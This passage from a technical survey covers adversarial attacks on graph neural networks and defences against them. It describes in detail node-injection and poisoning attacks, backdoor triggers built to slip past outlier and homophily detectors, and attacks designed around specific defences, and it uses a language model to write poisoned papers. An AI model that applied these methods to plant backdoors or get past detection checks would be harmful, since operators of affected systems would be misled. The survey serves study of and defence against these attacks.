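These rates are high for such a small budget, but they are hard to compare. On Cora-ML, TDGIA's error rate was 68.7% in one set of tests and 25.8% in the other. In the JANUS tests, Cora-ML's features could take any value in a continuous range, which gives an attacker more freedom and may explain much of the gap. On PubMed, even a random fake node raised the error rate from 23.7% to 62.8% in the TIRBA tests, so most of the increase there did not require a sophisticated method.

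In a test on a sample of 10,494 Amazon products, an outlier detector had an AUC of 0.90 for fake nodes made by TDGIA with HAO. Its AUC for JANUS's fake nodes was 0.48, no better than guessing. HAO evidently hid fake nodes from checks on homophily but not from a general search for odd features.

On Citeseer, JANUS still produced an error rate of 60.4% against GNNGuard, compared with 49.6% for TDGIA with HAO. That test added 1,000 fake nodes to a graph of 3,327, a sudden 30% increase that an operator might well notice.

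The two constraints that JANUS uses for concealment also made it more effective against an undefended GCN on Citeseer. Without them, its success rate fell from 66.9% to 43.2%. They may have helped by ruling out many useless options, which matters when the attacker has to search by trial and error.

Kohli and Sikdar's attack, also an evasion attack, can work without using the fake nodes' features. By default, these features are all zero, and the fake nodes do harm by connecting real nodes. In a two-layer GNN, a message can travel from one real node through a fake node to another real node that it would not otherwise have reached. The attacker queries the model once, collects its outputs in a matrix $Z$, and sets the strengths of the new links from the leading eigenvector of $ZZ^T$. For a linear GNN whose weights the attacker knows, a closely related formula gives the largest possible change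 in the outputs.

This attack is better suited to systems that accept an arbitrary table of link strengths as input than to citation networks, where a paper can't cite another with a strength of 0.3. Kohli and Sikdar themselves say that filtering the inputs can remove much of the worst damage.

### Features have to correspond to real text

Many of these attacks produce the fake node's features as a list of numbers. But someone attacking a citation network has to publish a paper, and the operator then converts its text into numbers by a method the attacker may not know. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of an attack's effect remains after this conversion. They used evasion attacks, and the figures below are a GCN's accuracy on PubMed, which was 87.9% without an attack.

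When the attacker could set the features directly, accuracy fell to 38.3%. Lei and colleagues then used a model to convert the features back into text, and fed that text to the GCN in the normal way. Accuracy fell only to 59.0% in their best attempt. The features of the recovered text had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 with the intended ones, because most lists of numbers don't correspond to any text. HAO raised the similarity to 0.59 by pulling the features towards those of real papers, but accuracy was almost the same, at 58.6%. The text was also incoherent, so a human reader would probably have noticed it.

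Next they used the language model GPT-3.5 to write misleading papers, for example on subjects unrelated to the rest of the graph. These were readable but did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 75.4% or higher. The model's writing ability was probably not the main obstacle, since it had no information about which features would mislead the GNN, but a newer model might still do better.

Their third method, WTGIA, gives the language model that information. It assumes the operator represents each paper as a record of which words it contains. An ordinary injection attack chooses the most damaging set of words, and the language model writes a passage containing them. WTGIA achieved the best compromise between harm and readability. However, it transferred poorly to operators who represented text in other ways, and operators could defend themselves much better by replacing the GNN with a language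 model that reads the text.

Results such as those for JANUS and TIRBA are therefore best read as upper estimates for graphs made of text. They may be more realistic where features are numbers that a user can enter freely.

### Poisoning with borrowed features

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, avoid the problem by borrowing features from existing nodes. Their attack poisons GNNs whose features come from a language model. The attacker can query the current model but can't see inside it, and looks for good fake nodes by a process modelled on evolution:

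1. Create a set of candidates, each with random links and a class from which to draw its features. The number of links follows the pattern in the real graph.
2. Score each candidate by how much it shifts the model's confidence about nodes within two links, plus its PageRank, a measure of how central it is.
3. Keep the best candidates, combine pairs of them, and make random changes to some of the results.
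4. After several generations, add the best candidate to the graph and start on the next fake node.

The score in step 2 measures each candidate's effect on the existing model, because measuring the true effect of poisoning would require retraining the model for every candidate. The attacker relies on that effect persisting after retraining. With fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on Cora, from 71.7% to 42.1% on PubMed and from 75.4% to 66.6% on OGB-arXiv, where 5% is about 8,500 papers.

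At this budget, GraphTextack never beat the best rival attack by much more than one percentage point, and on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, WTGIA did slightly better. Adding nodes was much more effective than altering text. On Cora, adding about 27 fake papers, a budget of 1%, did as much damage as the best attack that altered the text of every existing paper.

Ma and colleagues sample features for the new nodes but don't write papers that have those features. A real attacker could get the same features by copying existing papers, but duplicates are easy to find. Paraphrasing the existing papers might work, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

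### Poisoning under cover of privacy noise

The Devil's Hand attack (He et al.) works on systems where features can take any numeric value. The attacker links each target to one fake user, who sends extreme values disguised as privacy noise. The attacker needs no information about the targets or the GNN. The fake users link to each other just often enough to keep the graph's average degree unchanged.

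Stronger privacy makes this attack worse. Under one common method, the largest value that a user may send for a single number is

$$s = \frac{e^{\epsilon/2} + 1}{e^{\epsilon/2} - 1}$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. For $\epsilon = 1$ the limit is about 4, and for $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is about 400. In one set of He and colleagues' tests, the average loss of accuracy grew from 3% to 8.4% between these two settings.

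The attacker targeted 9% of users and added four fake users for every five targets. A GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 84.2% to 66.1% on Cora and from 89.2% to 79.1% on LastFM, a social network of music listeners. On Twitch it fell only from 61.2% to 58.4%. Twitch users average about 16 links, compared with four on Cora, so one bad link has less influence.

He and colleagues looked for the fake users by checking homophily, clustering the features and searching for odd communities, but found no clear anomaly. This makes sense for the features, because heavy noise makes honest users' data look extreme too.

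### Backdoors

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, unlike the attacks described above, which do damage as soon as the model uses the altered graph. To create a backdoor, the attacker attaches a small group of fake nodes, the trigger, to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with a chosen class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. Later, the attacker attaches a similar group to any node, and the model gives that node the chosen class.

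This requires more access than plain injection because the attacker has to control some training labels. That is plausible where users choose their own category, but less so where the operator's staff assign the labels.

Backdoor attacks have improved in response to defences. GTA (2021) generates a different trigger for each node, but its trigger nodes don't resemble the nodes they attach to. A defence called Prune removes many of these triggers by removing links between dissimilar nodes.

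*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai et al., 2023) introduced UGBA to get around this problem. UGBA first picks training nodes with typical features and surroundings, since a trigger that works on them should work widely. It then trains a trigger generator against a surrogate GCN, with a penalty for triggers that differ from their targets.

UGBA's triggers resemble their targets but are unusual compared with the graph as a whole. A defence called OD finds them by training a network to compress and reconstruct each node, and removes the nodes that the network reconstructs badly. UGBA's 2024 successor, DPGBA, trains its generator against an outlier detector until the detector can't distinguish the trigger nodes from real ones.

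The attack success rates on Cora show each attack defeating the previous defence. They come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, who introduced the defence in the last column:

| Attack | No defence | Prune | OD | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | 97.7% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 0.0% |

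The attacker poisoned 40 training nodes, each with a trigger of up to three fake nodes. The triggers contained at most 120 fake nodes in total, in a training graph of about 2,170 nodes.

### Finding poisoned nodes by dropping edges

RIGBD doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. It uses the fact that a poisoned node's prediction depends on its link to the trigger and should change sharply when that link disappears. An honest node's prediction usually rests on several neighbours, so losing one matters less. The method works as follows:

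1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Delete each edge with a probability of one half and record the new predictions. Do this 20 times, starting from the full graph each time.
3. Give each labelled node $i$ the score $s(i) = \sum_k \text{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$, where $p_i$ is the original prediction, $p_i^k$ is the prediction in round $k$, and KL measures how far apart they are.
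4. Rank the nodes by score. Take the label of the top node as the attacker's chosen class, and go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels. All the nodes above that point are suspects.
5. Train a new model that has low confidence in the chosen class for the suspects and fits everyone else's labels as usual.

In step 2, the model uses only the features of a node's neighbours, not the node's own. Otherwise, deleting edges would give the node's own features more weight and change the predictions for honest nodes too. With neighbours only, the average over a random half of them is the same in expectation as the average over all. The average over half varies more for nodes with few neighbours, so false alarms are probably most common among those nodes.

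Removing edges one at a time, though simpler, fails when a trigger has two links to its target, because the remaining link still carries the message. Random deletion removes both links in about a quarter of the rounds. The chance that this never happens in 20 rounds is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

On OGB-arXiv, RIGBD found 85% to 96% of the poisoned nodes, depending on the attack, and 90% to 96% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. The attacks succeeded at most 0.01% of the time, and ordinary accuracy was about the same as for an undefended GCN.

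Because of step 5, RIGBD can miss some poisoned nodes and still succeed. With two rounds and a 10% chance of deleting each edge, it found only 17% of the nodes that DPGBA had poisoned, but the attack's success rate was 1.9%. When Zhang and colleagues instead deleted the suspected nodes and trained a normal model, the success rate was about 80%. Even a model trained without any triggers assigned the attacker's chosen class to 35% of the Cora nodes with DPGBA triggers, compared with 14% for random guessing, because these triggers imitate the usual neighbours of that class.

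*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that existing defences, including RIGBD, often remove many clean nodes or leave part of the backdoor in place. RIGBD's own results on OGB-arXiv don't support the claim that it removes many clean nodes. The ranking rule in step 4 may be a more serious weakness, because it assumes the attacker chose a single class. An attacker who planted two backdoors with different classes might be able to make the list of suspects end too early.

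### A backdoor without a trigger edge

*Backdoor or Manipulation?* still described RIGBD as the state of the art in October 2025, but an attack called SPEAR has since exposed RIGBD's main limitation. SPEAR adds no nodes or edges. It hides its trigger in about 2% of a node's own features, which an attacker could do with accounts they already control. Because there is no trigger edge to delete, a poisoned node's prediction is no more sensitive to lost edges than a clean node's.

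Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, tested RIGBD against SPEAR, along with a new defence of their own, CoGBD. The attack success rates were:

| Dataset | No defence | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| PubMed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arXiv | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |

RIGBD did better in their tests against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, with attack success rates between 0% and 13%. These results are still weaker than those in its original tests, where the rates were near zero.

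CoGBD relies on homophily to detect triggers. A trigger in a node's features makes the node less like its neighbours. Attaching a group of fake nodes to a node has the same effect, but weaker. CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and its neighbours' combined features, and flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It then cuts the links of suspected trigger nodes and trains the final model to rely less on the labels of suspected targets, with weights that depend on the reconstruction error.

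Most of the flagged nodes must be clean. On OGB-arXiv, the flagged 3% of the training graph is about 4,000 nodes, and SPEAR had poisoned only 565. Accuracy did not fall (67.2% with CoGBD, 66.9% without), probably because the weights reduce the effect of wrongly flagged nodes and many flagged nodes have no label in training.

Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that any effective backdoor lowers the average homophily of the nodes it poisons, but the drop can be small. On Flickr, average homophily was 0.310 for SPEAR's poisoned nodes and 0.320 for clean nodes. All four attacks in their main tests predate CoGBD, so none of them is designed to minimise the reconstruction error that CoGBD measures. HAO got past the first homophily-based defences by optimising against the quantity they checked, and a backdoor attacker could try the same against CoGBD.

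## Do cleaning the graph and robust aggregation work?

An operator who suspects that a graph contains false edges but can't identify them has two main options. Graph sanitisation removes or weakens suspicious edges. Robust aggregation leaves them in place and changes how each node combines its neighbours' messages, so that a few false edges have little effect.

Cleaning the graph and robust aggregation both work fairly well against attacks planned on an ordinary GCN. They do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) built such attacks against seven well-known defences and found that measured robustness fell by 40% on average.

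### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Attackers mostly link nodes that have little in common, so the simplest defence deletes such links before training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, compared the words in two linked papers using Jaccard similarity:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ are the numbers of words that appear in only one of them. Wu and colleagues deleted every edge with a score of zero and trained a GCN on the remaining graph.

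In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three links. It removed a link to a paper whose similarity to the target was 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. The filter deletes both false links but can't restore the real one.

Under attack by Nettack, a GCN classified only 2.5% of 40 target nodes correctly on both Cora-ML and Citeseer. With the filter, it classified 60% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer. Filtering barely changed accuracy without an attack (80.9% before and 80.7% after on Cora-ML), though Wu and colleagues left out training runs with unusually low accuracy.

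The filter is weak because it keeps any edge whose two nodes share even one word. A stricter threshold would soon delete real links, since the genuine neighbour in the example scored only 0.113. *GANI* (2022) describes an injection attack that bases its fake nodes' features on those of real nodes in a chosen class. On Cora, the attack reduced the accuracy of a Jaccard-filtered GCN from 83.6% to 78.4%. Five other attacks in the same tests left accuracy above 81%.

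### Keeping only the main patterns

Another way to clean a graph is to ignore the features and look at the overall pattern of links. Singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a size $\sigma_i$ called its singular value. The largest patterns describe broad structure, such as communities, and the smallest describe individual details. Keeping the $r$ largest gives a low-rank approximation:

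$$A_r = U_r \Sigma_r V_r^{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

In 2020, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues noticed in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* that Nettack's changes to a graph show up almost entirely in the components of its adjacency matrix with small singular values. They kept only the ten components with the largest singular values, did the same for the feature matrix, and trained a GCN on the result.

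They argue that the changes around a single target form a star, and a star with $n$ edges has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two, so for a target with seven edges the star's largest singular value is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If the real graph's tenth-largest singular value is greater than 3, the approximation should discard the star. They estimate that fewer than 0.4% of nodes have enough edges for an attack on them to survive. The argument is rough because it treats the false edges as a separate graph, although they interact with the real ones.

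Under Nettack, the defence raised the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly from 1% to 59% on Cora-ML and from 2% to 64% on Citeseer. But the approximation also discards real detail, and without an attack it lowered the share from 82% to 76% on Cora-ML and from 83% to 80% on Citeseer.

Entezari and colleagues also tried to break their own defence, which was unusual at the time. Their attack, LowBlow, moves Nettack's changes into the large patterns, and it cut the defended GCN to 35% on Cora-ML. They did not consider this a serious threat because LowBlow visibly altered the graph's degree distribution. When they allowed only edges that preserved the distribution, the changes were again in the small patterns, where the defence could remove them.

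### Learning a cleaner graph during training

Jaccard filtering and low-rank approximation clean the graph once, before the model has learned anything. Pro-GNN, from *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), instead learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the GNN's weights $\theta$. Given a possibly poisoned graph $\hat{A}$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, S) + \beta_1 \|S - \hat{A}\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \left\| \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\|^2 + \beta_3 \|S\|_* + \beta_4 \|S\|_1$$

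- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the usual error on the labelled nodes, so the labels help to decide which edges to keep.
- The $\beta_1$ term keeps $S$ close to the graph that the operator has.
- The $\beta_2$ term penalises edges between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$, much as the Jaccard filter does.
- The $\beta_3$ term adds up the singular values of $S$, which pushes it towards low rank.
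- The $\beta_4$ term adds up the edge weights, which keeps $S$ sparse.

Training alternates between improving $\theta$ and improving $S$. The table shows accuracy after Metattack changed a given share of the edges:

| Dataset | Edges changed | GCN | Jaccard filter | Low-rank | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| Cora | 5% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
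| Cora | 25% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 52.1% | 69.7% |
| PubMed | 0% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| PubMed | 5% | 83.1% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| PubMed | 25% | 75.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 86.8% |

Pro-GNN was the best of the four in every row with an attack, and it lost little accuracy without one. A model that ignored the edges got 62.1% on Cora and 84.1% on PubMed. With a quarter of the edges changed, an operator would therefore have done better ignoring the graph than using the Jaccard filter or the low-rank approximation, and only Pro-GNN still benefited from the graph.

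Learning the graph and the weights together was important. A version that first cleaned the graph and then trained on it got 73.3% on unattacked Cora, almost ten points less than the full method.

Like Metattack, Pro-GNN is impractical for large graphs. $S$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, and training repeatedly decomposes the whole matrix.

### Reweighting edges at every layer

*GNNGuard* (2020) avoids the full table by adjusting only the edges that exist. At each layer, it compares the current representations of two linked nodes by cosine similarity. In the released code, edges with a similarity below 0.1 get no weight, and the others get weights that reflect how similar the two nodes are. The final weight mixes this new value, $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$, with the weight from the layer before:

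$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\, \omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\, \hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$$

The model learns $\beta$, which is between 0 and 1. Without this memory, a layer could suddenly drop a large share of the edges and make training unstable.

Like the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard relies on false neighbours looking different from the target. Injection attacks can make them look similar, as HAO and *JANUS* do. *JANUS* also tends to link the fake node to the target's existing neighbours. These links form triangles, which are common in real networks, so checking the pattern of links may not reveal the fake node either.

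### Replacing the average with a median

Robust aggregation can limit the effect of false edges without the operator having to identify them. In the earlier averaging example, two false neighbours brought the mean of +1, +1, +1, −2 and −2 down to −0.2. The median of the same five numbers is still +1. With a third false neighbour at −2, the median also turns negative, falling to −0.5, because the two middle values are now +1 and −2.

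The table compares how many false neighbours it takes to flip a node under each rule:

| Real neighbours | Mean, false neighbours at −2 | Mean, false neighbours at −200 | Median, either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 | 11 | 1 | 21 |

The median helps most when the attacker can choose extreme values, as with fake accounts whose features can be any number. It also greatly helps nodes with many neighbours. But if a node has only one real neighbour, two false ones are enough to corrupt its result whichever rule the operator uses, unless the false values are extreme. When there are at least as many false values as real ones, a rule based only on those values can't identify which group is real. This is a serious limitation for sparse citation networks like Cora and for new accounts.

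Real GNNs need a version of the median that works on lists of numbers and that gradients can pass through. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann proposed the Soft Medoid in 2020. A medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. The Soft Medoid is a weighted average that favours inputs near the centre:

$$\sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_i - x_j\|\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_k - x_j\|\big)}$$

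The result is close to the medoid when $T$ is small and close to the mean when $T$ is large. In the example with two false neighbours and $T = 1$, each +1 has a total distance of 6 from the other values and each −2 has a total distance of 9. Each false neighbour therefore gets about 5% of the weight of a real one, and the result is 0.90. With a third false neighbour, all six totals are 9, so the weights are equal and the result is −0.5 again.

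The Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours, which is slow for well-connected nodes. Geisler and colleagues later replaced it with a Soft Median, which only measures each neighbour's distance from the median. They also added a step that links each node to up to 64 others that a random walk from it often reaches. The combined method, Soft-Median-GDC, should help nodes with few links because it gives them more neighbours to take a median over.

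Hou and colleagues argued in 2024 that methods of this kind still leave a bias. If the penalty for disagreeing with a neighbour grows in proportion to the distance, every false neighbour keeps pulling with the same force however far away it is, and these pulls add up. Their model, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing. For two linked nodes whose representations differ by $y$ (after an adjustment for degree), the penalty is

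$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

Each layer of RUNG moves the representations towards values that keep the total penalty low and stay close to the nodes' own features. The penalty stops growing once neighbours differ by more than $\gamma$, so a very different neighbour has no influence. An attacker can still gain something from false neighbours that differ by less than $\gamma$. In response to criticism of earlier defences, Hou and colleagues tested RUNG with adaptive attacks.

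### Attacks designed around the defence

That criticism came mainly from Mujkanovic and colleagues. Nearly everyone who had proposed a defence had tested it against edges chosen to attack an undefended GCN. These tests show that a defence blocks those edges, but an attacker who knew about the defence would pick different ones.

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they worked and, before running any experiments, chose seven to represent the main approaches, usually the most cited of each kind. Five were the Jaccard filter, the low-rank approximation (SVD-GCN), Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. The other two were RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to its uncertain features, and GRAND, which blanks out random nodes' features during training and penalises the model if its predictions change.

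The attacker in these tests knew the data, the model and every detail of the defence. The tests covered poisoning and evasion on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15% of all edges, and attacks on a single node could make up to twice as many changes as the node had links. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence, and the undefended GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy.

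They designed the attacks as follows:

1. Work out which edges the defence removes or discounts, and look for damaging edges that it lets through.
2. While planning, replace any part of the defence that blocks or distorts gradients with a smoother stand-in. Put the original back for the final test.
3. For poisoning the whole graph, follow the gradient through the training process, as Metattack does. A new version, Meta-PGD, gives every possible edge a probability of being flipped and adjusts them all together, so it can reverse a bad early choice.
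4. Try several attacks, including ones built for other defences, and count the strongest at each budget.

The Jaccard filter took about half an hour to break. The attacker chose only edges that the filter would keep. The chosen edges joined nodes of different classes as often as the edges in attacks on a plain GCN did, so sharing a word was evidently poor evidence that two papers belonged to the same class.

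SVD-GCN took about three days, because gradients through the decomposition are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the largest patterns are concentrated on a few nodes. They estimated how much of a new edge between $i$ and $j$ would survive the approximation with

$$W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii} + P_{jj}), \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{T}$$

where the $v_k$ are the directions of the $r$ largest patterns. The resulting attacks favoured links to well-connected nodes. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%, far worse than the undefended GCN.

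This result doesn't directly refute Entezari and colleagues' claim that low-rank attacks are noticeable, because Mujkanovic and colleagues didn't require the degree distribution to stay the same. But they point out that an operator who has never seen the clean graph can't compare the poisoned graph with it.

Against GNNGuard, the attacker linked nodes with very similar features. The attacker also deleted more real edges than usual, because GNNGuard can weaken a false edge but can't restore a missing one. Pro-GNN was harder to attack. At first, the false edges did harm only if the operator trained from the same random starting point as the attacker. Planning the attack on several models with different starting points largely removed this limitation.

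To avoid choosing a single budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness to attacks on the whole graph by an area:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. The integral stops at $b_0$, where the two are equal, because beyond that point the operator would do better to discard the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the curve.

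Moving from fixed to adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML.

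The tests also show that nodes with few links are easier to flip, as the median example suggested. The number of changes needed to flip a single node was roughly proportional to its number of links. The share of one-link nodes flipped by one change was about the same as the share of five-link nodes flipped by five changes.

Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks should be the standard test, and that anyone who proposes a defence should have to show that it survives one. They acknowledge that their attacker knows far more than a real one would, so an operator facing a less informed attacker may see results closer to the older, more favourable ones. But defeating the Jaccard filter took half an hour, which suggests that much of the protection depends on keeping the defence secret. The defences may also be weaker than the figures suggest, since researchers have had years to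 refine attacks on the GCN and much less time to do so for each defence.

One test on a larger graph, OGB-arXiv, used a version of the Jaccard filter based on cosine similarity. The filter helped against the ordinary attack, but against the adaptive one it did slightly worse than using no defence. This was a single run, so it's weak evidence.

They also published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails the test is weak, but passing is little evidence that a defence is strong. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the graphs designed against it were left out. *GPromptShield* (2026) uses this collection of about 2,700 graphs to test its defence for GNNs that adapt to new tasks through a small learned prompt. This is a harder test than Metattack alone, but it isn't adaptive because all the graphs predate GPromptShield. Backdoor defences have the same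 problem, as RIGBD's failure against SPEAR showed.

### Adversarial training

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, in which the operator trains the model on the worst changes that an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X), y\big)$$

Adversarial training has worked well for images, but using it against graph poisoning raises particular problems. Its formula starts from the clean graph $A$, and the victim of a poisoning attack has only the poisoned one. Training the model to give the same answers on every graph close to the poisoned graph could reinforce the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues also attribute the gains reported before their paper to extra techniques, such as using the model's own predictions as additional labels.

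Gosch and colleagues found another problem in a separate 2023 paper, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. In the usual tests, the model sees the whole clean graph during training, including the test nodes, so it could get a perfect robustness score by memorising that graph and ignoring the attacker's later changes. They tested on new nodes instead, and used GNNs that can learn how far to spread messages across the graph. With both changes, adversarial training became one of the strongest defences against false edges. These results are for evasion attacks, though, and still depend on having a clean graph to train on.

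*Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* reports better robustness on four datasets with no loss of accuracy. It makes a low-rank approximation of the graph, then alters the patterns in that approximation instead of individual edges. This method particularly needs an adaptive test because the low-rank step in SVD-GCN was that defense's main weakness.

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) extends the idea to false labels and evaluates its defence on three published attacks that flip training labels without changing edges. Those attacks hardly change homophily, so a filter that detects dissimilar neighbours would probably miss them.

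### Asking a language model about each edge

Jaccard similarity misses the connection between two papers that use different words for the same thing, but a language model can assess whether their subjects are related. LLM4RGNN, which Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses GPT-4 to assess a sample of edges and trains a smaller model to reproduce its assessments. The smaller model then checks the graph and removes edges that look malicious, while another model adds edges that appear to be missing.

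In some tests, an attack changed 40% of the edges, and the repaired graph still gave better accuracy than the original clean graph. This can happen because real graphs also contain unhelpful links, and removing them improves accuracy even without an attack. Part of the gain therefore comes from better data rather than from detecting the attack.

An attacker who knew about LLM4RGNN could add false links between papers that plausibly belong together but have different labels. A paper on learning theory might well cite one on neural networks, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the text alone that the link was false. Current models should judge relatedness better than GPT-4, but that doesn't remove this problem.

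Language models can also help indirectly by giving a GNN better features. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on the text alone typically reduced such a GNN's accuracy by less than 5%. Random edge changes did similar damage only when they affected more than 10% of the edges, although an attacker with full access to the model needed to change fewer. Their injection attack therefore combines false links with false content.

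### Graphs where linked nodes differ

Most of these defences assume homophily, and the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues shows that their performance depends heavily on it. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, GNNGuard was the best defence, followed by GRAND. With GNNGuard, an average of 5.9% of targets were misclassified after one edge was changed and the model retrained. Across budgets of one to five edges, defences cut Nettack's average success rate after retraining from 54% to 24%.

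On Chameleon, one of the two networks without homophily, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and no attack then changed the model's prediction for any target. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model that doesn't use the graph gets a perfect robustness score however many nodes it misclassified to begin with. This makes it hard to interpret the benchmark's finding that defences work better on graphs without homophily.

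RUNG was the best defence on these graphs. The figures show the share of targets misclassified under the most successful attack in each case, with one changed edge:

| Dataset | Model | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | GCN | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| Squirrel | RUNG | 2.7% | 20.5% |
| Chameleon | GCN | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Chameleon | RUNG | 2.3% | 16.4% |

RUNG reduces most attack rates to 2% only for evasion, although Ngo and colleagues write this without that qualification. After retraining on the poisoned graph, the rates are several times higher, though still far below the GCN's. RUNG gives no weight to neighbours that are very different from a node, so some of its robustness here may come from using the graph less.

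The benchmark doesn't show how well these defences would work against a determined attacker. Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on the defended models, and it did about as well as the version planned on a surrogate model. That seems to conflict with the 40% drop that Mujkanovic and colleagues found, probably because they rebuilt their attacks around each defence, which Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out of their study. In 18 of the 45 poisoning settings with a defence, the simple baseline was the most successful attack, which suggests that the more sophisticated attacks used their budgets on edges that the defences had already discounted.

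Nodes with few links remained the easiest to flip, so Ngo and colleagues suggest concentrating protection on them rather than protecting the whole graph equally. Protection for a node with only one or two real links would have to come from its own features or from checking who added its edges, because so few real neighbours can't outweigh even a few false ones.

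## What protection can be mathematically guaranteed?

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as well as adaptive attacks like those that broke most of the defences in the previous section.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the proof only shows that attacks within a given budget would not change it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified for that budget. The proof doesn't cover larger attacks, though the prediction may well survive them. The operator also needs some other reason to think that the attacker will stay within the budget, since a guarantee against ten fake accounts gives little protection if opening an eleventh is easy.

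An evasion certificate covers changes made to the graph after training, when the model is fixed. A poisoning certificate must also cover changes to the training graph, which is harder because one false edge can alter the model's weights and therefore every prediction.

### Counting votes

Most of these certificates rely on a majority vote. In 2021, Levine and Feizi introduced the standard version for poisoned training data, first developed for images. The operator divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each group and gives each model one vote.

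Suppose 100 models vote on whether an account is honest, and 70 vote yes while 30 vote no. If each injected node can affect only one model's vote, an attacker who injects 19 nodes can switch at most 19 votes, which leaves a majority of 51 to 49 for yes. A twentieth node could produce a tie. The guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is, because the calculation already counts every affected vote as switched.

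Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extend the rule to graphs and other linked data. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the result holds for $r$ changes as long as

$$d\,r \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

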